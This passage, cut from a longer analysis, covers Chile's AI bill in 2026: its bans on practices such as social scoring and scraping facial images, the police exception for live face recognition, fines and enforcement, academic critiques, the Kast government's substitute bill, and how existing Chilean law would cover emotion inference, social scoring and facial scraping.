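- Subliminal manipulation stays banned, and the ban has probably become wider. CADE Project describes it as covering techniques that induce harmful behaviour "or undermine decision-making". The May 2024 text required damage to the person's own health. If CADE Project's paraphrase is accurate, hidden prompts that make listeners spend their savings on concert tickets would now be illegal. The exception for therapy with explicit consent remains.
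- Social scoring stays on the list, according to the Senate's description of the bill, which CNN Chile reported in November 2026.
- Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces also stays, with exceptions.

None of these accounts mentions the bans on exploiting vulnerabilities, biometric categorisation, scraping facial images or inferring emotions. This is weak evidence that the deputies removed these bans, because each account gives only examples. The accounts also don't mention the therapeutic exception for biometric categorisation.

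Amunátegui and colleagues were surprised that the bill does not prohibit manipulating the data developers use to build a system, which they consider particularly serious. For example, someone might plant false medical articles on the web so that a model learns them and repeats them to patients. The seven original bans concern what a system does or collects, so none of them covers an outsider corrupting it.

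### The police exception

The merger gave the committee two very different rules on live face recognition. The May 2024 text let the police use it against anything more serious than a petty offence, without requiring a warrant. The 2023 motion required a court order and limited the power to Chile's two national police forces, the Carabineros and the Policía de Investigaciones. They could use it only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

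- searching for specific possible victims of a crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence in the Penal Code

The last purpose is very broad because the Penal Code includes ordinary theft, so the judge would have been the main safeguard. The motion's ban also covered identification after the event. A supermarket that searched its stored footage for shoplifters the next day would have broken that ban but not the one in the May 2024 text.

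According to CNN Chile, the Senate describes the bill as allowing live biometric recognition only in "excepciones muy calificadas", or highly exceptional cases. That phrase fits the motion much better than the government's original exception. But it comes from a short public summary that could have described the original exception too generously, so it doesn't establish that the deputies added a warrant requirement.

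### Sexual deepfakes and the protection of children

The original letter (b) prohibited systems that harm people's honour, integrity or sexual development, particularly children's. The Chamber has since dealt with much of this in separate bills, which may matter more than any change to letter (b).

In July 2026 the deputies approved in general a bill on deepfakes by 129 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to CNN Chile's *Con multas de hasta $716 millones* (2026). The bill covers anyone who uses AI to generate, distribute or store realistic imitations of a person's image, body or voice without consent. Courts could order the material removed or blocked before it causes irreparable damage. The maximum fine is 716 million pesos, about half the maximum in the AI bill.

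The May 2024 text leaves out private users, such as a pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home, but the deepfake bill could cover them. Its test is also clearer than the one in letter (b), because it is easier to establish whether someone consented than whether a system "affects" sexual development.

A second bill, which the Chamber passed with 132 votes in November 2026, would ban social media for children under 14. It would also prohibit addictive algorithmic design and manipulation through AI, according to El Pingüino's *Cámara de Diputados aprueba proyecto que prohíbe el uso de redes sociales* (2026). If both bills become law, Congress could delete the vague second half of letter (b) with less harm to children. The laws might still not cover a chatbot that draws a child into a sexual conversation, since it could do so without imitating anyone.

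### Lists, fines and enforcement

The Chamber deleted the Technical Advisory Council, which would have proposed the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems. Of the changes to the lower tiers, companies would notice this one most. Durán, a witness cited by Amunátegui and colleagues, had criticised the council's composition given this role. Without the council, the ministry could draw up the lists alone, which would be quicker but would remove the guaranteed seats for academics, industry and civil society. If there are no lists, companies have only the definitions in Article 6 to go by.

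Article 6 doesn't name any high-risk sectors either. The Senate's description refers to strict limits and greater obligations for AI in education, employment, health and public order, so another provision may single out these areas. The definition of high risk still doesn't mention recruitment, which the 2023 motion listed along with school admissions and access to public benefits.

It is less clear who would enforce the Chamber text. CADE Project reports that a "dedicated enforcement authority" was removed in the first stage. A year later, the Senate described the bill as creating an institution to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. CADE Project's account fits better with Amunátegui and colleagues' outline of the Chamber text, which has sections on innovation, confidentiality and penalties but none on governance. However, the original enforcer was the Agency,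 which Chile created under a separate data protection law, so removing a dedicated AI authority would not necessarily end the Agency's enforcement role. The deputies also expanded the mandate of the Council for Transparency, the body that oversees access to public information.

The Chamber also changed the rules on incidents. Lawwwing's *Towards AI Regulation in Chile* (2026) explains that the May 2024 text gave operators 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Agency after learning that their system had caused it. The Chamber text defines an "incident" without the word "serious", and includes any damage to another person's property and any violation of copyright. On a literal reading, a delivery robot scratching a parked car is in the same legal category as a death. If operators must report everything in that category, important reports could get lost among trivial ones.

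### The Universidad Católica critique and the government's defence

In December 2025, two months after the Chamber's vote, Amunátegui and colleagues proposed dropping the risk tiers, along with the infractions and fines that depend on them.

Their broadest argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a framework law for it makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. A customer-service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while a system that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. An obvious reply is that the bill, as CADE Project describes it, regulates how people use AI and not the technology itself. Aldo Valle, who was science minister when the bill reached the Senate, defended it by arguing that the question is not whether Chile will use AI but "under which rules it will be used".

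The distinction between uses and technology works well for the two chatbots. The tiers would normally put customer service under limited risk and surgery under high risk, which is the distinction the critics want. It works less well for developers, because Article 6 counts development and testing as "use", so the bill regulates part of how the technology is made. A narrower definition of "use" would have made the distinction much more convincing.

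The critics also argue that the bill duplicates existing law. Chile already has laws on data protection and discrimination, and regulators for banks, health care and transport. A bank with an AI credit-scoring tool could have to satisfy both its financial regulator and the AI law, and their requirements might conflict. The critics would prefer to amend each sector's rules, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Their argument is good for credit scoring but weaker for practices that cross sectors, such as live face recognition in shops, stadiums and stations.

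They also object that classifying risk in advance puts the burden of uncertainty on innovators, who have to work through a bureaucracy before they can enter the market. The Ministry of Science replied in 2025 that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that high-risk systems face requirements only after they enter the market. The ministry is right that the bill requires no licence, but a careful company would still have to classify its system and prepare the documentation before launch. The cost of doing so is much lower than under the 2023 motion or the EU law.

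The critics' doubts about enforcement are harder to answer, and the Chamber's deletions did not make enforcement easier. These doubts draw on a 2024 consultation in which experts warned that companies without the money to comply would not declare that they use AI. The experts also doubted that the state would have enough trained staff to check. If anything, regulating uses rather than the technology makes this problem worse, because an inspector can test a product on sale but may never find out that an employer is using it to score job applicants.

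The critics want to replace the tiers with minimum technical standards for building any AI system, audits before public bodies use one, and civil courts to decide on damages. A company certified to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, would be legally presumed to have taken due care. Victims would generally have to prove fault, but the burden of proof could shift if an operator destroyed technical evidence or failed to keep its system traceable.

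This alternative gives companies more certainty, but it is a poor replacement for the bans. A certificate shows that a company manages its systems carefully, but those systems could still include one that scores citizens. The critics themselves point out that digital harm often consists of small losses to many people, which courts struggle to value and hardly anyone has the standing or incentive to sue over. Scraping a million faces from the internet causes this kind of harm. Collective lawsuits like those under Chilean consumer law might help, but someone would still have to discover the scraping and estimate each person's loss.

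## The 2026 proposal to replace the risk-based model

The Chamber text was already in the Senate when President José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, chose to replace it rather than amend it. The government filed its substitute on 4 December. According to press accounts, the substitute abandons the European approach of grading AI by risk and relies on other Chilean laws for penalties.

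### Lincolao's case against the tiers

In August 2026 the science ministry set out its priorities up to 2030 and announced that it was preparing a new AI bill. Lincolao argued that Chile can't just consume AI but must also create with it, as Arriaza reported in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (2026). By the end of the month the plan was to rewrite the existing bill completely. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), Lincolao called Boric's version "incongruente" (incoherent) and objected that it followed European law by focusing on risk prevention and bans. The new proposal would draw on the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which aim to encourage investment and innovation.

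In September she took a delegation to Washington to study how other countries handle AI standards and governance (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, 2026). Back in Chile, she told Gómez (*Ximena Lincolao*, 2026) that the choice between innovation and safety is a "false dilemma" and that the debate needs a different tone because "fear paralyses". She accepted that AI will increase unemployment and proposed training in response. In remarks Cooperativa published the same day, she said the law should enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels".

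Her point about experimentation applies better to the Chamber text than to the original. The original May 2024 text exempted most research and testing before a system reaches the market, whereas the deputies defined "use" to include both. A narrower definition would fix that without changing the tiers. Faults such as banning one set of acts and fining another, if that is what she means by "incoherent", could also be fixed without changing the tiers.

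Her best argument is about cost. Similar rules at home would add little for Chilean companies that sell in Europe, because they have to follow the EU AI Act anyway, but companies that sell only in Chile would have to classify their systems and document the high-risk ones for the first time. Whether the cost is worth it depends on how much harm the tiers would prevent, which the "false dilemma" argument leaves out.

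Singapore and the US, her two model countries, also have stricter rules than the comparison suggests. Neither has a national law that sorts AI into risk tiers, but Singapore's data protection law allows fines of up to 10% of a large company's local turnover. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans, and lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A country can manage without AI-specific bans if its other laws are this strong, so the case for the substitute depends heavily on Chile's other laws.

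### The warnings about rights

Experts responded that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*).

Besides the bans, Chile could lose the documentation and logging duties for high-risk systems. Suppose a company's CV screener rejects a woman because it has learned to mark down career breaks. Discrimination at work is already illegal in Chile, so she has a claim even without an AI law. Under the May 2024 text, the screener would also need technical documentation and logs once the ministry listed recruitment as high-risk, and these could help her prove what happened. Without such duties, she may never learn why the company rejected her. Amunátegui and colleagues, who also want to drop the tiers, would shift the burden of proof onto operators who fail to keep their systems traceable, but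 press accounts of the substitute mention no such rule.

In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) agrees with Lincolao that the debate shouldn't pit people who want to speed up AI against people who want to restrict it. He asks which governance model would protect people while letting Chile develop its own AI. He also worries about delay, since the technology is moving much faster than Congress.

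### Objections inside the government

According to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), Lincolao's draft drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's bills in Congress.

The objection made public in detail was about tax. The draft would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their equipment at once, and T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry rejected the benefit. That dispute did not concern tiers or bans. The legal objections may have been more relevant, but their content is not public. There is no sign that anyone in the cabinet defended the risk-based model.

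### The committee votes without the substitute

The ministry had promised its proposal for the end of September but missed that date. The Senate's science committee waited, then voted on the text it had. The vote took place on 26 October, according to Gandolfi, and CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported the result in early November.

The committee's five members are Rojo Edwards, who chairs it, Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. They belong to parties or groups with very different views of regulation. The text before them still had four risk tiers, a list of prohibited practices and fines of up to 20,000 UTM.

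The senators' unanimous vote is weak evidence that they support the tiers, because they were voting only on the idea of legislating and knew that a replacement was coming. Gandolfi also warns that the vote does not imply consensus on the obligations in the text.

The vote has one legal consequence for the substitute, because Chile's constitution allows only amendments that relate directly to a bill's central ideas. An opponent could argue that this bill's central idea was to regulate AI by risk, so a text without tiers is a different bill. This argument would probably fail, because the May 2024 bill also aimed to promote AI, and the substitute would still regulate it.

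The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments, subject to ratification by the full Senate. The government filed its substitute that day.

### What the substitute would do

The details of the substitute that follow come from press accounts, not from the amendment's own articles. Olmos and Rivera describe it as an enabling framework law with these features:

- People and companies may develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation.
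- The text concentrates heavily on the state.
- Penalties come from sectoral and general laws, not from the AI law itself.
- The use of copyrighted works and tax incentives would be left for the debate.

Lincolao's own summary was that it "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

The proposal very probably drops the four risk tiers. Cooperativa reported in October that the draft had no risk categories, which are much less useful in a law with no penalties of its own. Other ministries then criticised that draft, so the filed version may differ.

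It is less clear whether the seven bans would survive. A framework law can prohibit a practice and leave the punishment to another law, and the press accounts don't rule this out. Such a ban could still help a victim who sues for damages by establishing that the practice is unlawful, but it would do little to deter companies unless another law imposed a fine.

The "focus on the state" could mean duties for public bodies, a programme to get them to adopt AI, or both. If it means duties, the substitute would partly reverse the May 2024 text, which limited live face recognition more strictly for private companies than for the police. Rules for public bodies could restrict the police and leave companies subject only to general law.

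The proposal leaves copyright for later, which is surprising for a law meant to help innovators. The May 2024 text included a copyright exception that would have made it easier to train models in Chile. Unless the senators add a similar exception, AI developers would be worse off on this point than under the bill Lincolao criticised.

The substitute is separate from the deepfake bill that the deputies approved in general in July 2026. According to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), that bill recognises a right to "digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators.

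### Does "no prior authorisation" change anything?

Not much, compared with the government's earlier bill, which didn't require a licence either. Only the deputies' 2023 motion did.

Under the May 2024 text, Silva Ordóñez explains in *Bill regulating artificial intelligence introduced to Congress*, companies would have had to assess their own systems thoroughly and use only those that were not prohibited and met the standards for their risk class. A start-up could have launched a CV screener without prior authorisation, but it would have needed documentation, logs and human oversight in place. Under the substitute, it could apparently launch without them. The saving comes from removing these duties and the fines that enforced them, and describing it as freedom from authorisation makes the old bill sound more bureaucratic than it was.

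An explicit right to operate without authorisation could still limit regulators later. Suppose Chile's financial regulator required banks to submit AI credit models for approval. A bank could argue that Congress had guaranteed its freedom to use AI without permission, and the regulator might answer that its own, more specific law prevails. The same conflict would arise over medical devices if a health rule required registration before sale. The outcome would depend on whether the substitute's wording makes an exception for permits required under other laws.

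### The data protection law and the size of the fines

If the bans disappear, the main protection against the practices they cover would be Law 21.719, which rewrites Chile's 1999 data protection law and creates the Agency that the May 2024 text relied on for enforcement. The law, published in December 2024, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, three days before the government filed the substitute. Press accounts of the substitute don't confirm that it took effect on time. If Congress postponed it, the 1999 law still applies, with no dedicated agency and very small fines.

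The fines available without an AI law vary enormously. The table uses the same exchange rates as the earlier table of fines.

| Law | Highest ordinary fine | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill (May 2024 text) | 20,000 UTM | 1.42 million |
| Data protection law 21.719 | 20,000 UTM | 1.42 million |
| Consumer protection law 19.496, general maximum since 2018 | 300 UTM | 21,000 |
| Anti-discrimination law 20.609, as enacted in 2012 | 50 UTM | 3,500 |

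The data protection law has the same maximum fines as the AI bill: 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 UTM. It is harsher on large companies that reoffend, whose fines can reach 2% or 4% of annual revenue. Removing the AI bill's fines would therefore do little to reduce the penalties for a banned practice that also breaches data protection law, but the maximum fine would fall by a factor of 400 where only the anti-discrimination law applies.

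### Social scoring under existing law

Chilean law doesn't mention social scoring, but several rules cover parts of it. For example, a municipality might use residents' social media posts to help decide their place in the housing queue. Law 21.719 lets public bodies process personal data without consent only to carry out their legal functions, and it is hard to see how reading residents' posts would qualify. A resident could also ask a court of appeals to protect the constitutional right to equality before the law. The municipality would probably lose, but only if someone discovered the scoring and went to court.

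Private scoring is less clear. Suppose a rental platform rates would-be tenants by their friends, spending and online behaviour:

- Law 21.719 gives people the right not to be subject to automated decisions that affect them significantly. There are exceptions for contracts and for express consent, but the person can then ask for an explanation and for a human to review the decision.
- The anti-discrimination law prohibits distinctions that lack a reasonable justification and impair fundamental rights. It names socioeconomic situation as one of the suspect grounds.
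- Consumer law prohibits arbitrary discrimination by suppliers. *Inteligencia artificial en las relaciones de consumo* lists a circular from SERNAC, the consumer agency, on protecting consumers from AI systems, but SERNAC's interpretations bind only its own staff.

The platform could avoid much of this by having an employee approve each rejection and by claiming that the score predicts unpaid rent. A court would then have to decide whether that was reasonable. The tenant would have had an easier case under letter (d) of the May 2024 text, which required only detrimental treatment.

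Chile already has something close to a ban on social scoring with credit data. Law 20.575 of 2012 prohibits demanding a person's debt records in hiring, in school and university admissions, and before emergency medical care. It prevents the main danger of social scoring, which is that a score from one part of life is used to judge someone in another, and is more precise than letter (d).

Existing law also leaves ordinary credit scoring and means-testing alone, which letter (d), read literally, did not.

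### Emotion inference at work under existing law

Letter (g) would have directly prohibited a call centre from using AI to score how cheerful its staff sound. Under existing law, the staff would have to challenge the practice on general principles, though they would have good arguments.

Chile's Labour Code makes an employer's powers subject to workers' privacy and dignity. Any control measure must be suitable, general and impersonal. The Labour Directorate, which interprets the code, has long held that employers may install cameras for safety or for technical reasons but not merely to watch employees. That reasoning would count strongly against using cameras to score workers' emotions continuously. How it applies to software that analyses recorded calls is less clear, because a call centre has an ordinary business reason to check how its staff treat customers.

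Workers also have a procedural advantage that Diez Ringele found missing from the AI bill's civil remedy. In a fundamental rights claim, the worker needs to show only sufficient indications of a violation, and the employer must then justify the measure and show that it was proportionate. Trade unions can also bring these claims, which helps employees who are afraid to sue on their own.

Data protection law adds limited protection. It treats biometric data as sensitive and normally requires express consent to process them, but it defines them as data that can uniquely identify someone. Software that detects irritation in a voice doesn't need to identify the speaker, and the employer already knows who is on the phone. If the software's score isn't sensitive data, the employer could try to rely on its legitimate interests to process it. It couldn't safely rely on a consent clause in the employment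 contract, because the law presumes that consent isn't free when a company collects data that the contract doesn't require.

Existing law works better than the ban for the mining company that monitors its truck drivers for panic or rage, because the Labour Directorate's approach allows monitoring for safety. Existing law is weaker outside the workplace, where the Labour Code does not protect a pupil whose school measures boredom or a traveller whom a camera at passport control marks as nervous.

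### Facial scraping under existing law

Data protection law covers scraping faces from the internet better than it covers the other two practices. A photograph becomes biometric data when software turns the face into a template that can identify the person. A company that does this to millions of profile photos would need express consent from everyone in them, which in practice it can't get.

The fact that people posted the photos themselves would give it only a weak defence. Law 21.719 allows the processing of sensitive data that someone has manifestly made public, but only for purposes related to those for which the person published them, and people don't post holiday photos so that strangers can identify them. Knowingly processing sensitive data in breach of the law is one of its most serious infractions, with the same maximum fine of 20,000 UTM that letter (f) would have carried.

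Two differences remain. Letter (f) covered building the database itself, so the Agency would have had to prove only untargeted extraction. Under Law 21.719, it may have to prove when the photos became biometric data and why no exception applies. A foreign company is also harder to reach. The law applies abroad to companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour there, and a company that scrapes Chilean faces but sells its search engine only elsewhere would argue that it does neither.

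Removing this ban would benefit the police most. Letter (f) applied to them too. Without it, they could argue under Law 21.719 that they need no consent because identifying suspects is part of their legal functions. A court might still find indiscriminate scraping disproportionate, but it would have to weigh the interests case by case.
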